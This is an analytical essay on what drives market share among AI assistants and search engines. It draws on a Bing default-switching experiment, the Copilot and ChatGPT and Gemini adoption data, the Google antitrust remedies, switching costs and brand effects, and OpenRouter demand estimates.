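| Switch bonus | 1,059 | An offer of $1, $10 or $25 to use Bing for two weeks, followed by an active choice |

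The other 65 people were Bing users, who either made an active choice or received an offer of $10 to try Google.

Only 1.2% of Google users picked Bing when they had to choose a search engine, so very few were using Google just out of inertia. Among Bing users, 14% picked Google, although that group had only 32 people.

Experience with Bing made a much larger difference. The $10 offer persuaded 58% of Google users to switch for two weeks, and 33% of those who switched kept Bing when they had to choose afterward. On average, people who accepted the offer had initially rated Google well above Bing, and two weeks of use closed about a third of that gap. In an exit survey that allowed multiple answers, 66% of those who stayed with Bing said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it. The experiment can't fully separate getting used to Bing from discovering that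 it is good.

In the default-change group, 81% accepted the offer. These people made 66% of their searches on Bing after a week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months, though they could go back to Google after two days. When asked why they stayed, 38% said they preferred Bing, and 42% said they had forgotten to switch back or found it too much effort.

A larger share of this group stayed with Bing than of the people who used it for two weeks. They more likely stayed because nobody asked them to choose again than because they liked Bing more, since they had spent less time with it before they were free to leave.

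Many people don't care much which search engine they use, but some care a lot. Offering Google users $1 to use Bing gave it 31% of their searches over two weeks, and offering $25 raised that share only to 74%.

### Changing the product instead of the default

Allcott and colleagues also tested a worse version of Bing on a random half of the Google users who received the $10 offer. For these users, the browser extension secretly reversed the order of the ordinary results on each Bing page, so the most relevant links moved to the bottom.

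Among people who accepted the offer, the reversal lowered clicks on the top link by 15 percentage points and removed most of the improvement in their opinion of Bing. It reduced Bing's later share of their searches by only 3.4 points (standard error 2.9). The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 2, so the true effect could be moderate or zero.

The treatment changed one trait and left the right links on the page, so this is weak evidence that search engines can get worse without losing many users. For the same reason, comparing the 3.4 points directly with the effect of a default doesn't show that quality hardly matters.

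The researchers also estimated how much the extra data from a larger audience improves a search engine. They used Bing's records for 43,991 search terms that it hadn't seen in the previous year, and measured how the results improved as more people searched for each term. Each time the number of searches doubled, the results improved by the same small amount. With access to Google's data, Bing would raise the rate at which people click its top result from 23.5% to 24.8%.

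Allcott and colleagues call this estimate more speculative than their other findings because it rests on strong assumptions and comes only from new search terms. If the estimate is roughly right, Google's lead in search data gives it only a small advantage in quality.

### How much of Google's lead comes from frictions

The model can predict what would happen to the American desktop market if regulators changed the defaults, or if the frictions (switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality) disappeared. The last column gives the estimated benefit to the average user in dollars a year.

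| Scenario | Bing's share | Benefit per user |
|---|---|---|
| Present market | 11% | – |
| Everyone makes an active choice | 11% | $5.47 |
| Everyone knows both engines' true quality | 20% | $0.32 |
| No frictions | 24% | $5.92 |
| Bing is the default on every browser | 50% | −$72.93 |
| Bing is the default for two weeks, then Chrome users choose | 26% | $0.06 |

Removing all frictions would cut Google's lead over Bing from 78 percentage points to 52, so frictions account for about a third of the lead and people's preferences for the rest. Those preferences may include brand loyalty and habit as well as the quality of the results, so Google's own traits may explain less than two thirds of the lead.

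The frictions also reinforce one another. Making people choose doesn't help Bing if they underestimate its quality, and correcting their beliefs doesn't help if they never look at the setting. The combined gain of 13 points is therefore larger than the sum of the separate gains.

A default can gain a large market share without benefiting users. Making Bing the default on every browser would give it half the market, but many of the users who never reconsidered that default would strongly prefer Google.

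### What carries over to assistants

People learn how good an AI assistant or search engine is by using it, so a default can keep them from discovering a better one. This is probably less common with assistants than with search engines. Recon Analytics, a market research firm, surveyed American AI users over the 13 weeks to September 18, 2026, and found that 62% had tried at least two AI tools and 52% regularly used a second one. In the search experiment, only 6.6% of people did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default.

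Assistants also depend more than search engines do on people deciding to open them. A browser's default search engine gets a query whenever someone types in the address bar, but an assistant on a home screen gets one only if someone opens it. The closest equivalents of a search default are assistants that answer when someone presses a button on their phone and AI answers that appear above ordinary search results.

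The effects may not be the same size for AI assistants either. The experiment excluded phones, where changing a setting can be harder. Its participants do online surveys for money, so they may have been unusually willing to switch for a dollar. If users notice a wrong answer from an assistant, they may also respond to it more strongly than to a good link in the wrong place. Records of conversations could be more or less valuable to a developer than records of clicks are to a search engine.

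### Copilot and ChatGPT

Comparing Copilot with ChatGPT comes close to testing the effect of placement, because for years both ran on OpenAI's models. According to PYMNTS's *The AI You’re Given vs. the AI You Chose*, Microsoft introduced Copilot for its office software in March 2023, and later put it on the Windows 11 taskbar and gave it its own key on new keyboards. Many companies had already approved Microsoft as a supplier. If placement decided which assistant people use, Copilot should have become the most used assistant, at least in offices.

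Microsoft's distribution did not make Copilot as popular as ChatGPT. In June 2025, ChatGPT had almost 800 million weekly users and Copilot had 20 million, a number that had barely changed in a year, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft is struggling to sell Copilot to corporations*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. Many office workers had tried ChatGPT at home before their employers bought Copilot. The drug company Amgen paid for Copilot for 20,000 employees, but more than a year later they were also using ChatGPT, according to Tom's Guide's *Microsoft reportedly 'struggling' to convince companies to buy Copilot*.

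The gap between ChatGPT and Copilot is smaller among Americans who use AI at work. In PYMNTS's April 2026 survey of 2,663 consumers, 73% of those who used AI for their jobs used ChatGPT, 55% used Gemini and 47% used Copilot. The gap is also smaller when surveys count occasional users. In February 2026, 44% of American adults said they ever used ChatGPT and 17% said the same of Copilot, according to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026). Placement may do more to get people to try Copilot than to make them regular users.

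Recon Analytics describes Copilot as a product people have rather than one they pick. In its June 2026 figures, about 9% of respondents named Copilot among their work tools, but only 4% named it as their main one. Gemini's figures were 19% and 8%, though, so Copilot's users were about as likely as Gemini's to make it their main tool. ChatGPT's users were much more likely to do so, with figures of 29% and 21%.

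If ChatGPT and Microsoft's assistant use the same models, the models' traits can't explain why ChatGPT had forty times as many weekly users. The difference must come from the products built around the models, or from ChatGPT's head start and fame. The comparison therefore counts equally against the view that placement is decisive and the view that a model's success depends on its weights. It isn't a perfect test, because Microsoft and OpenAI may have used different versions or settings at any given time.

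Copilot trailed ChatGPT partly because it was a worse product. In the summer of 2025, customers complained that it was buggy and not good enough at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, according to an account in The Information summarised by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Bugs are usually faults in the software around a model. But Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive who set out to improve Copilot, proposed paying Anthropic for its models, which suggests he thought OpenAI's models were also part of the problem. Copilot now divides its work among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. However, ChatGPT also used OpenAI's models, so their weaknesses don't explain why it was so far ahead.

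### What placement did achieve

Copilot would probably have done worse if Microsoft had not bundled it with Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel. Epoch AI's *AI is a common workplace tool* (2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,021 American adults. Copilot was the most common paid AI service both among people who used AI mainly for work and among those who used it mainly for personal purposes. Epoch AI thinks this likely reflects the bundling.

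That lead is compatible with a low rate of uptake. Vivek (2026), in *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere, but barely anyone bought it*, reports that fewer than 4.5% of commercial Microsoft 365 customers pay for Copilot and that far fewer return to it every week. Microsoft 365 has so many customers that even a small fraction can be a large number of people. The low rate doesn't measure the effect of placement alone, though, because these customers have to pay for Copilot, and some may have objected to the price.

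Personal use of Copilot is also more common among people who use Microsoft's other products. PYMNTS found that 79% of the older workers who used Copilot for their jobs also used it in their private lives, compared with just under half of those with Macs. These groups differ in more than their computers, but the pattern is consistent with people continuing to use whatever is readily available.

Placement may matter most when the assistant is built into the program people already work in. Anthropic offers features for using Claude inside Microsoft's Office apps. Microsoft's internal data from late 2026 show use of these features stalling, according to The Information's *Microsoft Data Shows Claude Is Stalling Against Copilot in Office*. Copilot now uses Anthropic's models for some tasks, so the models themselves are unlikely to fully explain the stall. However, the data come from a competitor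 and cover a new product.

In September 2026, Microsoft refocused Copilot on work, ending one of its largest bets on AI, according to *Microsoft cambia el rumbo de Copilot y se enfoca en el trabajo* (2026), a Bloomberg story published in Spanish by Perfil.

Other assistants bundled with products people already have have also struggled to become users' main AI tool. Recon Analytics asked 5,751 people who had recently changed their main AI tool which one they had left and which they had chosen. Amazon's Alexa+, Meta AI and Copilot had the largest net losses. Most people who switched kept the old tool as a second or third choice.

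This evidence probably understates the effect of placement. Everyone in that group had made a change, so it leaves out people who never reconsider. In the search experiment, those people were the reason a default was so valuable.

### Gemini's two advantages

Gemini is the exception among the built-in assistants. 24% of the switchers moved to it as their main tool and 22% moved away from it, a small net gain. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites YouGov surveys of American users in which the share preferring Gemini rose 6.8 percentage points between February and July 2026. ChatGPT's share fell 5.9 points but remained well ahead.

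Google has made Gemini more prominent in Android, Chrome and its other services while also releasing better models. Either change could have attracted users, so Gemini's growth alone can't show which mattered more.

Users cite both placement and better answers as reasons for switching. About 9% of the people who switched to Gemini wrote in a reason in Recon Analytics' survey, and a quarter of these mentioned its placement in Google search, Chrome, Android or their phone. That is only about 30 people, and they chose to comment. When all switchers ranked their reasons, 19% of those who moved to Gemini put better answers first, compared with 17% of those who moved to ChatGPT. People may also overrate how carefully they chose, since few would say they used whatever was easiest to reach.

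Comparing iPhone and Android users might help separate the effect of default placement from that of model quality. PYMNTS found that about 83% of iPhone users and 65% of Android users had used ChatGPT in the past year, and it attributes some of Gemini's popularity on Android to being the default there. But iPhone and Android buyers differ in other ways, which could also explain the gap. A better test would track Gemini use on both kinds of phone before and after a new model's release. A better model should raise use on both, while better placement on Android should raise it mainly there.

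### Apple's choice

The iPhone is becoming a less useful comparison because Apple now relies on Google's technology too. In June 2026, Apple announced a new AI system based on models it developed with Google using the technology behind Gemini, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models* (2026). Apple adapted the models to run on its devices and its own servers. Gulf News' *Apple bets on AI again* reports that the system powers a rebuilt version of Siri.

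Someone who asks Siri a question hasn't chosen Google's technology and may not know it is there. The choice was Apple's, and it could have bought from another developer or kept using its own models. If Apple chose mainly on performance, the technology won its placement on merit, and S could be high. Price and Google's ability to supply the technology on a large scale could also have mattered. Google's existing arrangement to share search advertising revenue with Apple may have helped too.

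The deal doesn't give the Gemini app any users, but it leads to new models that use Gemini's technology, a form of success that user counts don't measure.

### The court order against Google

Regulators have tried to limit Google's use of contracts to secure default placement. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly through agreements that made its search engine the default on billions of phones and computers. The court announced its remedies in September 2025 and applied some of them to generative AI to keep Google from using the same tactics there.

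According to the Department of Justice, the order bars exclusive contracts for distributing Google Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app. Google can't make a phone maker carry Gemini as a condition of licensing another Google app, or stop a partner from offering rival AI products. It also can't tie payments to keeping any of the four products in place for more than a year. It must share some search data with certain competitors and offer to supply them with search results and ads.

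The order still lets Google pay for placement. Google spends $26 billion a year on default positions for its search engine, according to court findings that Allcott and colleagues cite. The one-year limit lets its partners reconsider every year, which would raise S if they chose the best product each time but would favour the company with the most money if they chose the highest bidder.

Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that the data-sharing requirement will do little for Google's search rivals. In their model, giving Bing all of Google's click data barely changes Bing's market share, because the data improve its search results only slightly and few people would notice. That prediction is about search and may not hold for companies that use the data to build AI products.

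Both sides have appealed. Google says it won its position by competing on the merits, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). This is partly true, at least of its early years. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticises the courts for letting Google keep the tools it uses against competitors, but agrees that it first captured the search market with a better product.

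The government wants the appeals court to uphold the monopoly ruling and stop Google from sharing search advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). States that joined the case want a ban on payments for default search placement. Without one, they argue, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*).

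The appeals were still undecided in early December 2026. Google and the Justice Department had jointly asked for a hearing as soon as December 9, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. They were also disputing the scope of the existing order in the lower court, according to Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes*.

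## Being first, brand and the cost of switching

ChatGPT became the most popular assistant without a phone, browser or office program of its own to distribute it. It did have an early start, as OpenAI launched it in November 2022. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), a survey of engaged users in late 2025, found that 72% of ChatGPT's users had tried it before any other assistant.

An early start can lead to lock-in if new users gain from joining the leader, as they do in Arthur's model. It can also help a company keep the users it has, because switching is a nuisance. But that nuisance gives new users no reason to choose the same assistant, so rivals can still win everyone who arrives later.

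### Who uses what

*Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who had used an assistant in the past month. Zou, who works at the company Profound, weighted the answers to match the estimated age and education of American AI users. A person's main assistant is the one they use for most of their tasks.

| Assistant | Had heard of it | Used it in the past month | Main assistant |
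|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 99% | 86% | 58% |
| Gemini | 96% | 77% | 25% |
| Claude | 79% | 34% | 7% |
| Copilot | 79% | 35% | 4% |

ChatGPT and Gemini reach similar numbers of people, but more than twice as many people use ChatGPT as their main assistant, so reach can't explain the difference. About two thirds of those who had used ChatGPT in the past month made it their main assistant, compared with a third of Gemini's users and a fifth of Claude's.

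ChatGPT's lead nearly disappears in programming, where it is the main assistant for 39% of tasks, Claude for 33% and Gemini for 15%. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, so they may notice more easily than other people when a less familiar assistant does better. Claude's share may also come partly from the coding software Anthropic has built around its models. Youth doesn't explain Claude's share of coding tasks, because although its main users average 33 years old, Americans aged 18 to 24 still rely on ChatGPT far more often than on Claude.

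Multihoming, or using several assistants, is common. The average person used 2.9 of the eight assistants in the past month, counting the four in the table and four smaller ones it omits. Four in five people had tried a second assistant, but only 43% divided their work by naming different main assistants for different kinds of task.

Awan and colleagues' survey gives an even higher figure. Of the 170 active users with complete data, 82% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months and 53% at least three. But this was a convenience sample of 388 people in 37 countries, recruited mainly through Reddit forums about technology and through professional networks. About 80% of those who described their habits used AI daily. People who read such forums probably try more assistants than most.

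Engaged users can differ greatly from the public. When the newsletter The Neuron asked its readers in April 2026 which AI tool they used most, Claude received 46% of 3,143 votes and ChatGPT 25%, according to *Claude Beat ChatGPT 2-to-1 in Reader Poll (Here's Why)* (Harvey, 2026). This is almost the reverse of what a 58% to 7% lead for ChatGPT would suggest. However, the engaged users and Zou's broader sample look similar in how likely they are to try a second assistant.

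### Do more users make an assistant better?

An AI assistant is useful even if nobody else has one, unlike a telephone. Awan and colleagues draw a similar contrast with social networks, where network effects keep people from leaving.

Direct network effects could still arise in small groups. If colleagues share projects that open in only one assistant, anyone who joins the team has a reason to use it too. This could lock in a team or a company, but others could settle on different assistants, so one provider wouldn't necessarily win the whole market.

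DeepSeek users in Awan and colleagues' survey rated recommendations as their most important reason for adopting it, at 4.02 out of 5. A recommendation helps someone discover an assistant but, unlike a network effect, doesn't make the assistant more useful to either person afterward. It is the same kind of influence as the copying in the Music Lab experiment, where early mistakes tended to fade.

A popular product can also attract complementary tools, as Windows attracted software, and those tools may then attract new users. This gives the leader little advantage if their makers can cheaply support several assistants. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets*, a paper from the Italian central bank, Taboga (2026) uses a broader idea of complements. Taboga argues that customers often buy a whole service, including applications, servers and contracts, and that these other parts protect established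 companies when a rival releases an equally good model.

Taboga's evidence includes share prices from July 2026, when the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model close to the best American ones. Within two days, shares in two other Chinese developers, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, fell by 35% and 17%. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have other large businesses, fell by about 1%. Other news moved the market on those days, and Taboga doesn't treat the falls as an effect of the release. Even if investors were reacting to Kimi K3, their guess about future customers could be wrong. The size of their other businesses, which has little to do with being first in AI, may also have protected Alibaba and Tencent.

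Learning from users' data may be a stronger source of increasing returns, since a better model attracts more users, whose conversations can help train an even better one. Allcott and colleagues estimated that this effect was small in web search. No comparable estimate seems to exist for AI assistants.

DeepSeek's history suggests that a developer doesn't need a huge audience to build a very good model. Its audience was small until a few weeks before the release of R1, which Taboga describes as roughly equal to OpenAI's o1 on benchmarks of mathematical and scientific reasoning. But developers can often check the answers to such problems automatically. Data from users may matter more for skills that are harder to check, such as choosing the right tone.

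Rivals may also be able to learn from the leader's data indirectly through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Taboga thinks the lasting value of private data depends on how well distillation works and what it costs, and that both are still unsettled. Users probably won't stop supplying the leader with data. About 60% of the people in Zou's survey didn't know whether their assistant's developer trained models on their conversations. Respondents' choices between hypothetical subscriptions implied they would pay only $2.97 a month to prevent this training, compared with $11.20 to stop human reviewers from reading their conversations.

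### Memory and saved history

People who switch to a rival assistant may lose what their old one remembers about them, and have to explain their job, preferences and unfinished projects again. *The Memory Wars* (2025) calls this the most potent form of lock-in so far, stronger even than in business software. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) adds that switching can also be psychologically difficult for people who have confided in an assistant about their relationships. It proposes that memory will increase the leading companies' share of use over time, unless people can take their history with them. Both papers base these claims on argument rather than measurement.

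Memory is unlikely to explain how ChatGPT got its lead. Assistants have only recently been able to recall whole conversations, so few early users can have stayed with one because of its stored memories. Anthropic added the feature to Claude only in October 2025, according to ITdaily's *Anthropic launches import tool to switch between AI platforms*. When Awan and colleagues asked people late that year which feature they most wanted, long-term memory was the second most common answer, after image and video generation.

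AI developers now help people transfer what a rival's assistant remembers about them. To switch to Claude, users paste a prompt from Anthropic into their old assistant to get a summary of everything it has stored about them, then copy the summary into Claude's memory settings. This takes less than a minute, according to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Adds Ability to Import Memory From Other AI Providers*. Google announced a similar tool for Gemini in March 2026 in *Make the switch*. People can also upload their full chat history from ChatGPT or Claude to Gemini, although getting the file may take up to a day, according to Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*.

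These tools don't remove the switching cost completely, because a summary can leave out details and a new assistant may make poor use of an old conversation. The tools should still help challengers more than the leader, since more people have memories saved in ChatGPT than anywhere else. Multihoming also weakens the effect of memory. Someone who writes code with Claude and plans holidays with ChatGPT builds up a history with both, and could move more work to either without starting from nothing.

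### Habit and a gap of 1.34 points

People may also stay with an assistant because they are used to it. Zou asked how much habit contributed to people's choice, and every group's score was above the midpoint of the scale. Claude's main users gave the lowest, at 3.3 out of 5. Gemini's main users reported the lowest switching costs, at 2.9, but were the least likely to use different assistants for different tasks. Many of them could apparently leave easily but haven't tried to, like people who never reconsider their default search engine.

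Awan and colleagues asked 69 people who paid for ChatGPT what they would do if the price rose by 25%. About 44% said they would keep their plan, and 20% said they would switch to a competitor. The rest said they would move to a cheaper plan or stop using AI. People may overestimate how readily they would act on these intentions.

ChatGPT doesn't seem to stay ahead because its users are more satisfied. On a five-point scale, Claude's users gave it an average of 3.80, while ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78. The samples were small, so the results are compatible with a true difference of about a third of a point between ChatGPT and Claude in either direction. People also tend to keep the assistants that suit them, so two assistants could have equally happy users even if one were better for most people.

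A YouGov survey from March to July 2026 reduces this last problem by including former users. Claude had the highest net satisfaction score, at 56.2, ahead of ChatGPT and of Gemini, which scored 46.5, according to TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT*.

In Awan and colleagues' survey, the strongest evidence suggesting an advantage from being first comes from ratings of ChatGPT alone. The 100 people who had started with ChatGPT gave it an average of 4.16 out of 5, while the 39 who had used another assistant first gave it 2.82. Awan and colleagues suggest that people who start with ChatGPT judge it more generously because it set their expectations, but they add that a survey taken at one time can't establish this.

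The gap of 1.34 points may instead arise because unhappy users leave. Suppose half of the people who start with ChatGPT would rate it 4.5 and half would rate it 2.5, for an average of 3.5. If four fifths of the unhappy half stop using it, the remaining users would rate it about 4.2 on average. People who came to ChatGPT later have had less time to give up on it, so their average could still be near 3.5. Departures would then produce half of the observed gap even if being first had no effect on anyone's opinion. Consistent with this, people who had used ChatGPT for longer were slightly more satisfied with it.

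The 39 people who started with another assistant are also unusual, because they did so even though ChatGPT was the most famous. They may have wanted something it didn't do well. At most 12 of them had switched to ChatGPT from another main assistant, so many of the 39 were probably rating their second choice.

Researchers could measure the effect of being first by giving people who had never used AI a randomly chosen assistant, letting them try the others later, and asking everyone to rate all the assistants, including any they had stopped using.

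### What the name is worth

Unlike habit, a famous brand can attract new users as well as keep existing ones. People can't choose an assistant they haven't heard of, however good its model is. Almost every AI user in Zou's survey had heard of ChatGPT, but one in five hadn't heard of Claude and more than half hadn't heard of DeepSeek.

Reputation also seems to help ChatGPT among people who have heard of several assistants. Zou asked which providers people trusted most. Among people who knew of an assistant but didn't use it, the share who put it in their top three was 60% for Gemini, 54% for ChatGPT and 41% for Claude. Among each assistant's own users, the share was 78% for ChatGPT and 76% for Claude, so ChatGPT's advantage over Claude is among non-users. Of the 592 people who ranked both, 59% placed Claude higher.

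Zou concludes that Claude earns trust through use. But people who already trusted Anthropic may have been more likely to try Claude, and Zou acknowledges that one survey can't separate these explanations.

A direct test of a brand's effect would show people the same answers with and without the maker's name, assigned at random, so any difference in ratings would come from the name. Researchers could also swap the names. If people liked an answer from Claude more when it carried ChatGPT's name, the gain would come entirely from the brand. No published experiment seems to have done this well with real brands and human judges, although a few have included part of the design.

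In Karim's *Artificial Aesthetics* (2026), 117 Americans rated answers from ChatGPT 5.1, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4.1, which they knew only as models A to D. They then said how much of a $15 allowance they would spend on access to their favourite, and bid $6.70 on average. Karim describes a "brand premium" for ChatGPT, because people who chose its answers bid more when they found the writing more attractive. But they didn't know which company's model they had chosen, so the ChatGPT name can't have caused this unless they recognised the model's style. The bids were also hypothetical.

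Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, had 403 American adults debate with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which they randomly introduced as either an American model called DiscoveryAI or a Chinese one called ZhengheAI. Before the conversation, the Chinese label lowered trust in the model's honesty and good intentions, but not in its competence. After three rounds of debate, people had changed their minds about equally under either name. A label may therefore matter more before people use a model than afterward. However, the invented names had no reputation of their own, and being persuaded by a model is different from choosing to use it.

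Some evidence suggests that a description can affect how good a model seems. *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (Klesel and Messer, 2026) reports an experiment with 365 people in which those who chose a small model described as eco-friendly were less satisfied and rated its quality lower. Klesel and Messer call this a placebo effect, but participants chose their own model, so those who chose the small one may have differed from those who chose the large one.

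*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) comes closest to the ideal design. It compared texts by ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under true names, false names and no names. In one comparison, the score for Claude's texts fell from 60% under their true name to about 18% when they were labeled as Gemini's. However, the judges were the same three AI models, and names may not influence their judgments the way they influence human customers.

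### A smaller share of a larger market

*数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February. That number grew to 1.2 billion in November, although ChatGPT's market share fell below half that year.

The falling share is good evidence that ChatGPT hasn't locked in the market as a whole, because a locked-in leader's share would climb towards 100%. But existing users may still find it hard to leave. For example, in a market of 100 people where nobody ever switches, 80 might use the leading assistant. If 200 newcomers arrive and 35% of them choose the leader, it will have 150 users, but its share will have fallen from 80% to 50%.

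Multihoming (using several assistants) also lowers the leader's share. In Zou's survey, 86% of people had used ChatGPT in the past month. If each person were counted once for every assistant they used, as they seem to be in Sensor Tower's figures, ChatGPT would have only 29% of the total.

The growing number of users is equally hard to interpret, since people may stay with ChatGPT because they like it or because leaving is a nuisance. Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026) describes a study of mobile app use from May 2023 to December 2025. The study found that every major model launch coincided with growth across the whole market, with little sign that one company gained at another's expense. But the market was expanding rapidly anyway, so launches would have coincided with growth even if they hadn't caused any.

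Daniel McCarthy, who co-wrote the study, sees the same pattern in the protest over OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon. OpenAI's active user count barely changed just afterward, while Anthropic's rose sharply. Switching must be fairly easy if many people left ChatGPT and newcomers replaced them. But most people may have added Claude and kept ChatGPT, in which case the flat total is weak evidence of how hard it is to leave.

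Changes in people's favourite assistant are more informative, because someone can try Gemini without liking ChatGPT any less. In the YouGov surveys that EMARKETER cites, 33.7% of American AI users preferred ChatGPT in July 2026 and 18.2% preferred Gemini. Based on the changes since February, ChatGPT's lead over Gemini had shrunk from about 28 percentage points to under 16.

New users are unlikely to account for all of this drop. If a fifth of them preferred ChatGPT, the number of American AI users would have had to grow by about 43% in those five months to lower its score that much. Some existing users have therefore probably changed their favourite, although many of them may still use ChatGPT.

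## Buyers who can switch easily

Surveys can't easily show whether people keep using ChatGPT because they like it or because switching is a nuisance. Software developers who buy access to models through OpenRouter, an online marketplace, can switch much more easily. They pay by the token, and they can try another company's model by changing one line of code and paying from the same account.

No model comes preinstalled on OpenRouter, which passes on each developer's posted price and adds a fee of about 5%, so buyers get no volume discount for staying with one supplier. Its weekly traffic grew from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. Because switching models on OpenRouter is technically so easy, Lisk (2026) used it to study whether models are becoming interchangeable, but warns that it is only one part of the wider market.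 Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* that its share of that market is about 1% or less.

Factors other than a model's own traits still influence these buyers. They can see who made each model, and some developers offer models free for a while. OpenRouter also publishes a ranking of the most-used models, which *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) describes as influential, so buyers can copy one another, as the visitors to Music Lab did.

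### What extra capability is worth

Zhang and colleagues assume that each buyer picks the version with the most appeal, after adding a random amount for personal taste. Under a standard assumption about how tastes vary, a version's share relative to the rest of the market depends on its appeal in a simple way:

$$\ln\left(\frac{s_{it}}{s_{0t}}\right) = d_f + w_t + \theta k_i + \beta \cdot x_{it} - \lambda \ln p_{it} + e_{it}$$

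The symbols have these meanings:

- $s_{it}$ is version $i$'s share of OpenRouter's tokens in week $t$, and $s_{0t}$ is the combined share of free offers and of small models that have no benchmark scores.
- $k_i$ is the version's capability, a single number that combines its scores on many benchmarks. One unit is a standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a priced model from the average.
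- $\theta$ is the sensitivity of adoption to capability.
- $p_{it}$ is the price per token, and $\lambda$ is the sensitivity to price.
- $x_{it}$ stands for speed, context window, whether the model reasons at length before answering and whether its weights are open. $\beta$ gives the weight of each.
- $d_f$ is an advantage that all versions from developer $f$ share, such as a famous name.
- $w_t$ covers anything that affects every version in a given week, and $e_{it}$ is whatever remains.

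Zhang and colleagues fitted this equation to 261 versions, using 11,004 weekly observations from February 2024 to May 2026. They estimate $\theta$ at 2.74, so one more standard deviation of capability multiplies a version's share by $e^{2.74}$, or about 15. The standard error is 0.37, so the data are compatible with a multiplier from about 7 to 32. Versions from the same developer typically differ by only 0.45 standard deviations, after allowing for the other variables, and that difference multiplies a version's share by about 3.4.

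The developer term $d_f$ removes the effect of a developer's reputation if that reputation stays constant. To allow for reputations that change, Zhang and colleagues also gave each developer a separate term for every quarter. This barely changed the estimate, which became 2.88. Neither method removes the effect of a single product line's reputation, such as that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models.

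Zhang and colleagues don't report the sizes of the developer terms, which would come close to directly measuring how much a developer's name adds. Even those figures would combine the effect of reputation with that of any unmeasured quality that all of a developer's models share.

Their appendix gives indirect evidence. When a release puts a developer further ahead of its main rivals, the extra lead in capability shrinks from 0.51 to 0.20 standard deviations within a year, while the extra revenue does not measurably decline. Customers may be staying because of reputation or habit, but they could also be staying because of the developer's later releases, and the revenue estimate is imprecise.

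Anthropic's record is also hard to interpret. It had the most revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of 116 weeks. That might suggest a powerful brand, but Anthropic also released 8 of the 30 most advanced versions from that period, typically a week after a rival's release. Its position was less secure when measured by tokens. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in 2025.

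OpenRouter has also hosted models without their makers' names. OpenAI tested GPT-4.1 there as "Optimus Alpha" before its release, and Fradkin (2025) reports in *Demand for LLMs* that it saw substantial use in two popular coding apps. So a model can attract users without a famous name. But Zhang and colleagues class such models as free offers, and some people may try a mystery model out of curiosity, so Optimus Alpha's popularity doesn't show how much the OpenAI name would have added.

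### Why old versions lose their share

A version's market share changes after release even though its weights stay the same. Zhang and colleagues followed frontier versions, meaning those among the most capable tenth on sale when they were released. They started counting in the fourth week to give buyers some time to adopt the new version. The median frontier version lost half its share of OpenRouter's revenue in the next twelve weeks and had about 4% of that share left after a year.

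A model version's income didn't necessarily fall. Total revenue on the marketplace grew about twelvefold during a typical version's first year, so the median version still on sale after a year earned only 8% less than at the start.

Zhang and colleagues trace where the lost share goes by using a reference group of versions that are at least 26 weeks old and haven't changed in price. They assume that the appeal of these versions is constant, so if the group's share falls by 5% in a week, they infer that the alternatives have become more attractive and divide the loss among the products that gained.

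By this method, newer versions from rival developers take 84% of the share that a frontier version loses in its first year, and newer versions from its own developer take 14%. Price changes account for almost none of the loss. The estimates are based on only 28 versions, and the 95% confidence interval for the rivals' part runs from 63% to 112%. (It can exceed 100% because other changes may partly offset the loss.) The rivals' part also depends on the minimum age used for the reference group. It stays between 76% and 90% if that minimum is 12 to 45 weeks, but falls to 53% if it is a year.

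The calculation also assumes that a new Claude draws customers from an older Claude no more readily than from any other model of the same size. When Zhang and colleagues relax this assumption, the part that goes to a developer's own newer versions rises to about a third, while rivals still take 79%. (The two add up to more than 100% because the old version gains slightly in other ways.)

These results show who gains, but not why. Buyers might simply like new things. If capability is the reason, the demand equation implies that a version whose rivals keep up with the frontier should lose share at a yearly rate of

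$$\theta(1-s_i)\,g$$

where $s_i$ is its average share and $g$ is the yearly growth in the capability of the best model. With $\theta = 2.74$, $s_i = 0.016$ and $g = 1.03$, the rate is 2.78, which amounts to a fall of 94% in a year. The accounting of gains and losses, which doesn't use $\theta$ or $g$, gives 92%.

In a test of individual releases among rivals of comparable capability, better newcomers didn't take more from older versions in the eight weeks around their release. But each eight-week period averaged about three such releases, so their effects overlap and the test could easily miss a real difference.

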